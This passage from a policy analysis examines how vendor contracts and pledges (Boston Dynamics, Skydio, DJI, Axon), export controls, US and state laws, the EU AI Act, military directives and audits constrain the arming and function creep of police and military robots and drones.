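This almost certainly breached the user agreement, which a Boston Dynamics employee had earlier said barred customers from harming people "or simulating harming people", as Gizmodo reported. The breach was easy to notice because MSCHF advertised it. Boston Dynamics publicly condemned the project several days beforehand, and MSCHF said the company also offered two more robots free if the artists took the gun off. The show went ahead anyway and was broadcast live, so any later penalty would have come too late to prevent the image the company wanted to avoid.

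MSCHF was an unusually hard customer to deter because it wanted the conflict and didn't need a working Spot after the show. A police department with trained operators and a service plan has more to lose, but it can also hide a breach more easily.

### The 2022 open letter

By 2022 hobbyists and a few defence contractors had attached guns to commercial robots, and videos of them had spread widely online. Carpenter (2023), in *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing*, says this is why six leading companies published an open letter in October 2022. Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and explore technical features that might reduce the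 risk.

The letter had large gaps. The companies said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. They set no penalty for breaking the promise and appointed nobody to check compliance. They didn't define a weapon, so it is unclear whether a tear-gas canister on a police robot would count. They also promised nothing about surveillance. The letter bound only the companies that signed it, and Ghost Robotics, whose robot dog had appeared with a rifle a year earlier, did not sign.

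Boston Dynamics still stands by the pledge. In July 2026 its website still carried *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities*, which presents the letter as part of a long-standing policy. The company's contracts still ban weapons, and a customer who arms a Spot loses the right to run it.

The Chinese company Unitree says it does not sell to the military, but some of the robot dogs that Chinese soldiers displayed in the 2024 exercise with Cambodia appeared to be Unitree models. The same year, an American company, Throwflame, began selling a flamethrower mounted on a robot dog that also looked like one of Unitree's. Neither example proves that Unitree broke its promise, because a third party can buy a robot and arm it without the maker's help. A maker can therefore keep such a promise and still have its robots armed by others.

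The letter required no reports, so the absence of a scandal is only weak evidence that the other four companies have kept to it.

### Axon's school drone

Companies can also set limits for themselves, for example through an outside ethics board. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing a remotely operated drone with a Taser to stop school shootings. It did so even though its outside ethics board had voted firmly against the project, EFF reported at the time.

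The board's earlier work had led Axon to ban face recognition on its body cameras, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). But the board was only advisory. Its former chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, said he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to make the announcement without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Within a week of the announcement, nine of the 12 members had resigned, writing that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner."

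Axon paused the project almost at once. The board could not stop the announcement, but resigning made the disagreement public, and the embarrassment seems to have led Axon to pause after the board's advice had failed. A board can use this kind of pressure only once, and Axon could still resume the project. EFF was still describing it as paused in June 2026, but since the pause Axon has bought a company that makes drones for both military and police customers.

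### Skydio changes its mind

Skydio, the largest American drone manufacturer, supplies many of the drones that police send to emergency calls. In July 2020, as it moved into government work, it published principles that included "We will not put weapons on our drones". Its customer contracts have since become less restrictive.

| Date of Skydio's terms | Limit on weapons | Exception for governments |
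|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | No use as a weapon, as part of a weapons system or to target a weapon | None |
| April 2026 | The same | "duly authorized governmental actions" |
| September 2026 | No use as a weapon or as part of a weapons system; no separate mention of targeting | "lawful government actions" |

The version from Skydio (2023) was a flat ban, but by April 2026 the company had added the exception. On 15 June its chief executive, Adam Bry, explained the change in a podcast interview, The Verge's *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*. Bry said that earlier statements had led people to believe the company would stop the military from arming its drones, and that he had "gotten some things wrong" in this area. The US Army had experimented with grenade droppers on Skydio drones. Some employees wanted the company to stop this, but Bry thought it was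 not Skydio's place to decide.

Bry first argues that the armed forces, rather than companies, should decide policy on weapons. In his view, soldiers risk their lives and their commanders answer to elected leaders, while an engineer in a Silicon Valley office does neither. The armed forces also employ people whose whole job is weapons policy. Bry accepts that they will make mistakes and that companies may join the debate, but he thinks a company that writes a ban gives democratic processes too little credit.

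Bry's second argument is that a ban in the terms of service drives away responsible customers without stopping dangerous ones, which he calls adverse selection. The American military has lawyers who read the terms, so it will probably obey them or buy from someone else. Terrorists and hostile states will ignore them.

A practical difficulty also underlies both arguments. Skydio can't design a drone that is good at inspecting power lines but useless to a soldier on reconnaissance, because both jobs need much the same qualities, such as good sensors, long flights and reliability.

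Both arguments have force in war. If an ally is defending itself against an enemy that arms every drone it can buy, a maker's refusal does not reduce the number of armed drones the enemy has. Skydio had already made the accountability argument when it announced its principles in 2020, saying that private industry should not be "the final arbiter" of how customers behave.

The second argument is weaker when applied to police. If responsible customers obey the terms, a weapons ban should work on police departments, which are lawful buyers with their own lawyers and are the customers who cause function creep. Bry's claim that bans fail against terrorists is no reason to expect them to fail with police. But the exception in Skydio's current terms extends beyond the armed forces to any "lawful government actions", which would include those of a police department in a state where no law forbids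 armed drones. Bry was answering a question about the military and did not say that he wanted police to arm their drones, but his company's contract leaves that decision to legislators, most of whom have not made it.

Bry relies on local democracy to constrain police use. City councils approve the contracts, residents can object at meetings, and Skydio offers a public dashboard that shows where each drone flew and what ground its camera covered. Skydio added the camera coverage after a woman feared that a police drone had been watching her on her own property. The dashboard is useful, but it records flights without limiting them. Bry calls the drones narrow and precise, "like a flying body camera". DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) disputes this, reporting that the site's editor saw police Skydio drones in New York hover over "No Kings" protesters, land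 to change batteries and return to the same spot. Skydio's terms do not specifically forbid this. Vendor conditions mostly address payload changes and cover task and data changes much less.

DroneXL regards Bry's case as both defensible and self-serving, since it removes limits on what a defence contractor may sell. It also points out that the 2020 principles were still on the company's website, and they remained there in November 2026. Skydio had promised that it would not itself put weapons on its drones, so DroneXL goes a little too far in treating the Army's tests as a breach of that promise. In a test in Germany that DroneXL reported in June 2025, soldiers dropped live grenades using a 3D-printed attachment. Most readers of the principles would still have expected Skydio to object. Bry did not withdraw the other half of the sentence containing the promise, in which Skydio opposes fully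 autonomous lethal weapons, and in the Army's tests a person released the grenade.

Skydio can change its terms by publishing a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the product, although changes don't affect perpetual software licences already granted. A council that approved a purchase in 2023 partly because Skydio banned weapons would not necessarily hear that the company had dropped the ban. Boston Dynamics, by contrast, can amend a sale contract only if the customer agrees in writing.

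### DJI, Unitree and the open market

DJI's experience supports Bry's point about adverse selection. The Chinese company, which makes most of the world's consumer drones, says its products are for civilian use and that it does not sell them for combat. For that reason, it suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded.

Both armies kept using DJI's drones in very large numbers to find artillery targets and drop grenades. Volunteers and dealers bought them in shops in other countries and carried them to the front. Each resale put another buyer between the drone's user and anyone who had made a promise to DJI. Soldiers posted videos of the breaches, but a video of a drone dropping a grenade doesn't show which shop sold it or which customer DJI could punish.

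Unitree has the same problem on a smaller scale because it also sells cheap machines through dealers. A promise not to sell to armies covers only the first sale. To control resales, a maker would need to know who each new owner was and have some leverage over them, which few buyers of a cheap drone would accept.

### Conditions on arms exports

Governments that export arms also attach conditions to sales, and unlike most companies, they send people to check that buyers comply. A country that buys American military equipment must agree to use it only for approved purposes and not to pass it on without permission. Since 2015, American policy has also required buyers of military drones to promise not to use them for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people.

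The checks depend on the type of sale. For commercial sales, the State Department runs the Blue Lantern programme. Before approving a licence, officials may ask the embassy to confirm that the buyer exists and has a plausible need for the goods. After delivery, embassy staff may visit to check whether the equipment is where it should be. For sales between governments, the Defense Department runs Golden Sentry, in which officials inspect storage sites and, for the most sensitive weapons, compare serial numbers with their records.

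These checks are better at finding missing equipment than at detecting new uses of equipment the buyer still has. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, raised this problem in a 2022 review of equipment sent to Central America. The United States had provided jeeps to Guatemala for border security and fighting drug trafficking, but Guatemalan authorities had used them to intimidate people, including staff of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission. Counting the jeeps would not have revealed this misuse.

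Export conditions are stronger when the new use requires something else from the supplier. Italy, for example, waited about four years for American permission to arm its Reapers. The condition delayed the change and gave a second government the chance to refuse, but the United States eventually agreed. Requiring the exporter's consent protects against uses the exporter dislikes, which may not be the ones that worry people in the buyer's country.

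### When the customer is stronger

Anthropic, an American AI company, makes software, not robots, but its dispute with the US Department of Defense shows what a vendor may risk by insisting on limits to how its product is used. Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and argued that a private supplier should not dictate military decisions. In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other defence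 contractors. Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. In June The Verge still described a "brewing controversy" over the company's limits.

Few robot makers would want to repeat that experience over a police contract, though a city has much less power to retaliate than the Pentagon. A vendor's willingness to lose a customer depends on how large the customer is and what else the vendor sells. Boston Dynamics sells Spot mainly as an industrial robot, so a picture of an armed Spot could lose it more in factory sales than it would gain from police sales. Skydio also has many industrial customers, but police and armies are central to its business.

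| Arrangement | Hold over the user | How a breach would come to light | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased Spot | Strong: the company owns the robot | Inspection, news, repairs | Probably high |
| Sold Spot | Moderate: software and repairs | News, repairs | Probably high |
| Skydio drone owned by a government | Strong: software and online services | News, flight data | Low for weapons, since lawful government use is exempt |
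| DJI drone bought through a shop | Weak | Videos, but the buyer is often unknown | Some: DJI gave up direct sales in two countries |
| American Reaper in Europe | Strong: parts, missiles and permission | Official checks and requests | Depends on foreign policy |

The ratings are judgements based on contracts and vendors' public conduct, since companies rarely publish how often they investigate or punish customers. No robot maker is publicly known to have sued a police department for arming its robots. That could mean the clauses deter police, few departments want to arm their robots, or vendors ignore violations.

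Skydio has strong control over its customers but has chosen not to use it against armed government drones. Under its current terms it can suspend an account on suspicion of a breach, deactivate the software and demand the remaining subscription fees. Its customers also have fewer alternatives since December 2025, when American regulators blocked approvals for new DJI equipment and removed much of Skydio's cheaper competition. A police department that disliked a weapons ban would therefore have found it harder to switch suppliers, so the ban would have lost Skydio fewer sales at about the time the company was giving it up.

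Vendor control also creates risks for the public. A company that can see how its robots are used may hold sensitive police data, and one that can switch off a robot for a breach of contract might do so by mistake during a rescue. A contract penalty, such as loss of the warranty, would also have done little to deter the police in Dallas, who were prepared to blow up the arm of their own robot.

A city planning to buy robots can write the weapons ban from the maker's licence into the purchase contract. The contract can also require the maker to tell the council about any request for a weapon mount, and bar both the maker and the police from changing the ban without a public vote. The ban would then still cover the robots the city already owns if the maker later changed its policy.

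## How government permits and statutes limit use

A law binds every owner of a robot, including one who never signed the maker's contract, and the maker cannot relax it by publishing new terms. But most legal limits apply only when some event triggers them. If a city requires a council vote only when the police buy a robot, they can add a gas canister two years later without one. Laws on robots therefore differ most in what triggers a new decision, which can be a new purchase, payload, software update, purpose or operator. In American laws on armed drones the trigger is mostly the payload, while in the European Union's AI Act it is mostly the purpose and software.

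### The federal rule on armed drones

Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 prohibits operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" unless the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it. A dangerous weapon is anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) lists guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers as examples. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000.

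Section 363 applies only when an armed drone flies, so a police department could buy and store one without breaking it. It does not cover ground robots, so it would not have applied to the Dallas robot even if Congress had passed it before 2016. The section also sets no criteria for exemptions and requires no public hearing, which leaves a decision about police weapons to an agency whose expertise is in aviation safety.

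The main uncertainty is whether the law covers less-lethal weapons. In *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools* (Magill, 2025), Justin Marston, the chief executive of Campus Guardian Angel, said federal law allows drones to carry pepper spray and flash-bang grenades because they fall outside its definition of a dangerous weapon. The FAA also has no authority over flights inside a school, since indoor space is not part of the national airspace. The indoor-flight argument is stronger than the one about the definition, because a flash-bang is a small explosive that can burn people and a Taser sometimes kills, so a court could find either "readily capable" of serious injury. Marston said the company was talking to the FAA anyway.

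In 2026 Congress added a narrower limit, barring the Department of Homeland Security from using its funds to buy long-range drones with "kinetic capabilities" or to add such capabilities to drones it has. The Coast Guard, which is part of the department, was buying its first MQ-9Bs, long-range drones from the same family as the Reaper, to watch the maritime border. It had announced no plan to arm them, but the American military had been firing missiles from similar aircraft at boats it suspected of smuggling drugs. Donnelly reports in *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long-range drones* that negotiators wanted "to keep the status quo". The first draft would by mistake have stopped the Pentagon from buying armed drones too, and the House had to correct it.

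The department's funding act, the U.S. Congress' *Homeland Security and Further Additional Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026), became law on 30 April. Legis1, which tracks legislation, lists the ban in section 219 beside $98 million for the aircraft. This is one of the few cases in which legislators restricted a payload while paying for the platform. As Donnelly quotes it, the ban covers money from "this or any prior Act", so Congress would have to repeat it to cover money it provides later.

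### Ohio, Massachusetts and the bills that failed

The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4561.63* (2026), in force since 6 October, bars police agencies from using or authorising a drone "armed with any lethal weapon". Officials cannot grant exemptions from it, as they can from the federal rule. But it is narrower, because it covers only lethal weapons, while the federal test includes serious injury. Police who wanted to put a Taser on a drone would argue that it is not lethal because the manufacturer designed it to incapacitate. Neither rule covers ground robots.

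The same law, House Bill 251, limits surveillance. Police generally need a warrant to collect data by drone wherever they would need one to enter in person (Marcy, 2026, *H.B. 251 Bill Analysis*), and the bill restricts the use of data collected without one. So using the same drone for a new purpose or in a new place can require a judge's approval. But a Senate committee widened the exceptions. The additions include cases where evidence is about to be destroyed and the collection of information from a public area (Marcy, 2026, *Synopsis of Senate Committee Amendments*). The exception for public areas matters most for function creep, because a drone bought for searches and later sent to watch a march would be filming a public street.

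The Massachusetts Legislature's much stricter bill, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would criminalize making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating a robot with a mounted weapon. A first offence would carry at least 18 months in jail. The bill covers ground robots as well as drones. It defines a weapon as any device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury", including chemical irritants, so calling a device less-lethal would not exempt its maker.

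The bill exempts the military and some defence contractors. It would also let police use armed robots to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and to test or train for the permitted uses. The second of these police exceptions covers only the destruction of property, although the Daily Hampshire Gazette described it more broadly as covering "imminent threats". Police would have to report every quarter on each use of an armed robot, and anyone harmed by a violation could sue.

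The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026. Supporters had filed similar bills in every session since 2017. The Massachusetts Legislature still listed it with the Senate's budget committee on 16 July, and the formal session was due to end on 31 July, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). An earlier version, which Governing reported was backed by both Boston Dynamics and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, failed in the 2023–2024 session. A maker that already bans weapons by contract has a commercial reason to want the same ban in law, because a law would also bind competitors and second-hand buyers of its robots.

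California came closer to enacting a ban, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, AB 2681, which deliberately contained no exception for police, according to POLICE Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024). In New York, a state senator's bill would cover robots with weapons, unarmed robots that might injure someone, and surveillance robots. LegiList's *S 3049* (2025) shows that it was in committee in January 2026. Ohio has enacted a law, but it is among the mildest of these measures, and the most ambitious bills have not become law.

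### The De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act

A bill in Congress would let police use some armed drones despite the federal ban. Senator Jim Justice, a Republican from West Virginia, introduced the bill, S. 4309, on 15 April 2026. The *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) reaffirms section 363, but would give the FAA two months from enactment to set up a pilot programme for police to use drones with "nonlethal" weapons against active shooters.

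The FAA would work out how to check the weapons and train the operators, and would assess how well the drones perform indoors. It would report to a House committee within three months of the programme's end, then start writing a permanent approval process for police and manufacturers within another 60 days. The bill sets no length for the pilot. It also doesn't make the permanent process depend on the results, so the FAA would have to start writing approval rules even if the drones performed badly.

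Some of the terms are strict. The drones must be American-made, and police must operate them, which appears to rule out Campus Guardian Angel's private pilots. An "active shooter event" requires someone who is killing or trying to kill people and who would continue to threaten lives unless force were used immediately.

The bill's definition of a nonlethal weapon is looser. The weapon must be "explicitly designed and primarily employed" to incapacitate people while minimising deaths and permanent injuries, and its effects must be meant to be reversible. The definition depends on design and intention, and sets no maximum rate of death or injury. Under the bill, nonlethal weapons may also include some that meet the federal definition of a dangerous weapon. Its drafters evidently doubted Marston's view that less-lethal payloads are already legal.

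Supporters argue that the drones would save the lives of officers, bystanders and suspects. Senator Jim Justice (2026) says they would protect officers "without ever needing to use deadly force", and gives a Taser as an example payload. That argument is most plausible in an active shooting, where a Taser would probably replace a gun. The National Police Association endorsed an earlier House version, according to The Droning Company. The 2018 act restricts weapons on drones but not camera drones, which police in Chula Vista have flown thousands of times. The Droning Company is therefore wrong to claim that the act generally prohibits police from using drones in federally regulated airspace.

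Justice's announcement describes a wider programme than the bill does. It gives "an active shooter or hostage event" as examples, but the bill covers only active shooters, and many hostage-takers are not shooting anyone when the police arrive. If the sponsor already thinks the drones are useful in hostage scenes, police departments will probably ask to use them there next. An FAA rule limited to active shooters could at least require them to get permission first.

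LegiList's *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (2026) shows no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Justice introduced it. The earlier version, the U.S. Congress' *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025* (2025), dates from May 2025. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes one of them first.

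### San Francisco's two votes

California's AB 481 required police to seek approval for military-style equipment, including equipment they already owned. San Francisco's argument over lethal robots began in 2022, when the city's police had to submit a policy for their 17 robots under the law. The first draft did not mention force. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence forbidding the use of robots as force against any person. The police replaced it with one allowing robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other kind of force would do, and Peskin accepted the change.

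The San Francisco Police Department explained that, in extreme cases, a robot could carry an explosive charge to breach a building with a violent or armed person inside, and that the charge could also "incapacitate or disorient" that person. *San Francisco Police Can Now Use Robots for Potentially Deadly Force* (POLICE Magazine, 2022) reports that the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy, with amendments, by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November. After a week of protest, the board reversed its decision, banned the use of robots for deadly force and sent the question back to committee.

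A law that forced the police to list old equipment exposed a use that nobody outside the department had been discussing. The supervisors still approved lethal robots on the first vote, with the policy in front of them, and changed their decision only in response to public anger.

EFF describes the final text as a ban on deadly force by robots, which is narrower than headlines about a ban on "killer robots" implied because it doesn't restrict less-lethal force. The ban may not fully cover the explosive charge either, because the department classed such a charge as an intermediate force option, and as a higher category only "in the case of serious injury or death". Under that classification, officers could use a charge meant to stun and learn only afterwards whether they had used deadly force, so an effective ban has to classify the charge before it is detonated.

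The 2022 argument also did not settle how the city would control drones. The police began flying them regularly about two years later, and Lipton and Hussain (2026) write in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that drone use has since outpaced the department's written policy and evaded local and state oversight. The department has now proposed a new policy.

### Testing the wording

In its June 2026 article, EFF argues that a sound ban must cover both drones and ground robots and prevent them from doing any bodily harm, including with Tasers, pepper spray, rubber bullets and "kinetic strikes" (blows from the machine or something it fires). It also says cities and states should refuse to buy armed models. In November, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans were realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones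 and robots. That claim overlooks section 363 and Ohio's new law, but it is nearly true for ground robots.

*Police Robots*, a template for legislators from the Policing Project at New York University's law school, contains model rules on accountability, force and surveillance. According to an article on the National Criminal Justice Association's website, the framework opposes the use of robots for either lethal or non-lethal force. Under the accountability rules, regulators would list the permitted uses in detail and forbid the use of data for any purpose not on the list. Agencies would publish the purpose of each deployment, and an outside official, such as a state attorney general, would audit them. Vendors would need to be able to disable robots that police use illegally.

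These texts differ most clearly in three cases: a drone with a Taser, a drone that police deliberately fly into someone, and an improvised bomb that officers attach to a ground robot, as in Dallas. The answers below are interpretations of the wording, since no court has ruled on any of these cases.

| Rule | Taser drone | Ramming drone | Improvised bomb on a ground robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 363 | Unclear | Probably allowed | Not covered |
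| Ohio's 2026 law | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Not covered |
| Massachusetts bill | Banned | Probably allowed | Banned, unless police count it as destroying property |
| San Francisco, 2022 | Not covered | Not covered | Banned if classed as deadly force |
| EFF's requirements | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Most of the texts do not cover ramming because they define a weapon as something mounted on the machine. When an operator flies a drone into a person's face, the drone itself is the weapon, with nothing mounted on it. Massachusetts would also forbid using a robot to restrain someone or to threaten a crime, but hitting someone is not restraining them, and police would argue that a lawful use of force is not a crime. This gap already matters because the school drones in Florida are designed to ram people.

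An older New York City proposal handled this better by banning both armed robots and any use of a robot substantially likely to cause death or serious physical injury. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the bill as a model for that reason. The second ban depends on the likely effect, so it would cover a robot carrying a bomb, even if nobody had foreseen that use, and a heavy drone flown at high speed. It might still allow police to ram someone with a light drone. Hoodline (2026) reported that a new bill against armed police robots was before New York's council in April.

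The Massachusetts bill bans explosives by name, but it has an exception that allows destroying property during an imminent threat to life. Officers who blew up a wall to kill someone behind it, as in Dallas, could say that they were using this exception. San Francisco's police similarly described their own plan as breaching a structure. One extra clause would close this gap by forbidding officers to set off an explosive under the exception when they know or expect that a person is within its range.

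EFF's wording is the only one in the table that covers all three cases, but it also has the most serious drawback, because it would forbid a Taser drone even at a siege where officers are about to shoot. Newsom's veto of the California bill also rested on the value of less-lethal options. A legislature that wants to keep such options could allow one narrow use and list its conditions, as the federal bill partly does. It would then have to resist every later request to widen that exception, and Britain's original limit on Tasers lasted only three years.

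### Purpose and modification in the EU's AI Act

None of these American rules applies when a robot gets new software. The European Union's 2024 AI Act does cover software changes, through two definitions. The "intended purpose" of an AI system is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A "substantial modification" is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose.

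The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that identifies people at a distance by their faces or bodies. Before selling such a system, the provider must manage its risks, document how it works and put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if the same police force keeps using it.

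The Act also specifies who is responsible after a system's purpose changes. Suppose a police force buys drone software that counts the people in a crowd, then adapts it to identify them from stored video. This change makes the software high-risk, so the police force legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original maker must supply the information the force needs to comply, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The Act therefore places a legal burden on the user for data and software creep, which American law rarely does.

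But the provider writes the intended purpose, and a company that sells its software for "public safety operations" has set a baseline so broad that few later uses would depart from it. The Act also governs AI, not weapons. A remotely operated drone may contain no relevant AI system, in which case national police and firearms law would govern mounting a Taser on it.

The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army lends one to the police, even temporarily, the system has to comply with the Act. The Act is unusual in changing a system's legal status when its operator changes, at least if the new operator has a civilian purpose. Lending a drone from one police force to another has no comparable legal effect.

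Many of these duties have been slow to take effect. The Act's bans, including the one on most live face recognition by police in public places, have applied since 2 February 2025. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, unless someone significantly changes the design.

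### What military reviews require

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, concerns weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets make it substantially different.

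That list would cover several kinds of function creep. A sentry gun approved for shooting down drones over a desert base would need another review before the army set it to fire at vehicles in a town, even if the gun were unchanged. The directive also requires retesting after software changes. But the senior review doesn't apply to remotely operated weapons, so arming a Predator today would not require it. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Because the directive is internal policy, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

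Legal reviews of weapons cover remotely operated systems. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to repeat the check when they modify a weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Reviewers decide whether a weapon is lawful in war, for example whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians, so they would approve a surveillance drone fitted with a lawful missile, however far that is from the drone's stated use.

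In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. The directive still applies, but if the department replaces its models every few months, officials will have to decide far more often whether a change is "substantial", and they will be under pressure to decide that it is not.

The laws and policies described so far differ as follows in what makes someone decide again.

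| Rule | New purchase | New payload | Software update | New purpose | New operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 363 | No | Yes, once a drone flies with a dangerous weapon | No | No | No |
| Ohio's 2026 law | No | Yes, for lethal weapons on drones | No | Partly, through warrants | No |
| Massachusetts bill | Yes, for armed robots | Yes | No | Partly, through warrants | Yes, for armed robots |
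| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk AI | Only if the AI changes | Yes, if substantial | Yes | Partly, from military to civilian use |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for most autonomous weapons | Yes, if substantial | Yes, if substantial | Yes, if substantial | No |

### Approving updates in advance

A permit that required a new council vote for every software update would soon fail. Manufacturers release updates often, many of them to fix security holes, and the council would start approving them without reading them. Medical device regulators faced the same problem with AI software that manufacturers keep improving.

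Since 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. Under the agency's final December 2024 guidance for AI software, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. Once the plan is approved, the maker can release any update that follows it without applying again. An update outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after sale.

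A city could attach such a plan to a permit for the four-legged hostage robot described earlier. The plan might allow better balance, longer battery life and security fixes, provided the maker showed that the robot still stopped when its operator let go of the controls. It would also list changes that always need a public vote, such as a weapon mount, software that recognises people, patrols without an operator, and access for another agency. The maker would have to publish a plain description of every update so that someone outside the police could check whether it needed a public vote.

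The comparison with medicine fails in two ways. The FDA employs engineers and doctors who can tell whether a manufacturer has described an update accurately, while a town council has perhaps one lawyer and must rely on the police department's description. A state agency could do the technical work for every town. The FDA's plans also bind manufacturers, not doctors. American doctors may lawfully use an approved device for a purpose the agency never reviewed, and this off-label use is common. A police permit copied from medicine would therefore control updates but leave officers free to take the same robot to a park. The permit would also have to limit the department to a list of permitted calls, and someone would have to compare that list with the deployment log.

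## What audits of use policies find

American officials and campaigners who have audited police use policies since 2022 have found many missing reports, vague logs and undisclosed attachments. They have found few forbidden flights, partly because the missing records are the ones that would reveal them.

### From the policy to the consequence

A complete audit of a police drone programme has seven steps.

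1. The police write a policy that states what each machine is for and who may use it. If the policy allows "other situations", an auditor will find few breaches however the police use the drone.
2. They make an inventory of every platform and payload. An auditor who doesn't know that a drone can break windows will not check whether anyone used it for that.
3. Operators log each use, with its time, place, purpose and payload.
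4. The auditor chooses which entries to check, ideally at random, so that the police cannot steer the choice.
5. The auditor compares each chosen entry with the policy, and with evidence the operator did not write, such as the video or the recording of the emergency call.
6. The auditor publishes the result, including anything the police did not hand over.
7. Someone with the power to act disciplines the operator, grounds the drone or changes the policy.

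Few real reviews get through all seven, and much depends on who carries them out. The Gardena Police Department's *AB 481* (2026), a self-report, lists complaints about its sponge rounds, a less-lethal munition, as "None" and internal audit results as "NA". That may be accurate, but a department can only count the complaints it can find. The City of Oakland's *Evaluation of Tracking Systems for Military Equipment* recommended adding a tick-box to the police's internal-affairs software so that staff could search for complaints about such equipment at all.

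An internal audit comes from a unit inside the police that has full access but answers to the chief. An independent audit comes from an official outside the department, such as a city auditor or an inspector general, who has a right to ask for records. Campaign groups usually work from what the police publish, so they can spot a missing report much more easily than a false one.

### How many flights to check

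Suppose a department makes 10,000 flights in a year and 1 per cent of them, or 100, break the policy. An auditor who picks 100 flights at random has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one breach, because the chance that all 100 are permitted is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With 300 flights, the chance of finding a breach is about 95 per cent.

This assumes the auditor can recognise a breach from its log entry. If an operator follows a march and logs the flight as "public safety", the entry shows no breach. If only a fifth of the breaches are recognisable, the auditor is in effect looking for 20 flights in 10,000.

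| Flights checked | Chance of finding a breach if all are recognisable | Chance if a fifth are recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 18% |
| 300 | 95% | 45% |
| 1,400 | Over 99% | 95% |

Better logs therefore help auditors more than bigger samples do. Auditors can also focus on the vaguest entries. If all 100 breaches were among 1,000 flights logged as "other", a random sample of 30 of these flights would include at least one breach about 96 per cent of the time, though the auditor would need the video to recognise the breach.

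### What AB 481 requires

California's AB 481, the law that brought San Francisco's robot policy to a vote, is the largest test of this kind of oversight because it covers every police department and sheriff in the state. It defines "military equipment" by a list of 15 categories, whether or not an army uses the item. Drones and ground robots are first on the list, which also includes armed vehicles of any kind, tear gas and flash-bang grenades. Because the law refers to "unmanned, remotely piloted" vehicles, a police department might argue that it doesn't cover a robot that patrols by itself. A council can close that gap by adding equipment to the list.

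The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 "Military Equipment" Use Policies* (2024) sets out departments' duties under the law. A department must publish a policy giving each model's capabilities, authorised uses, costs and training, and get it approved by the elected body that oversees the department. The department needs approval again before it borrows equipment, works with another agency that uses such equipment locally, or uses what it has "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved". This requirement covers changes of payload, task and operator better than any of the laws on armed drones. It is weaker on changes in how data is used, because a detective who searches old drone video for a new reason is not obviously using the drone.

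Every year the department must report how it used each type of equipment and why, along with complaints, internal audits and violations of the policy. It must hold a public meeting within 30 days of publishing the report. The council then decides whether each type of equipment has met the law's standards. If a type has not, the council must refuse to renew its authorisation or require policy changes that resolve the problem.

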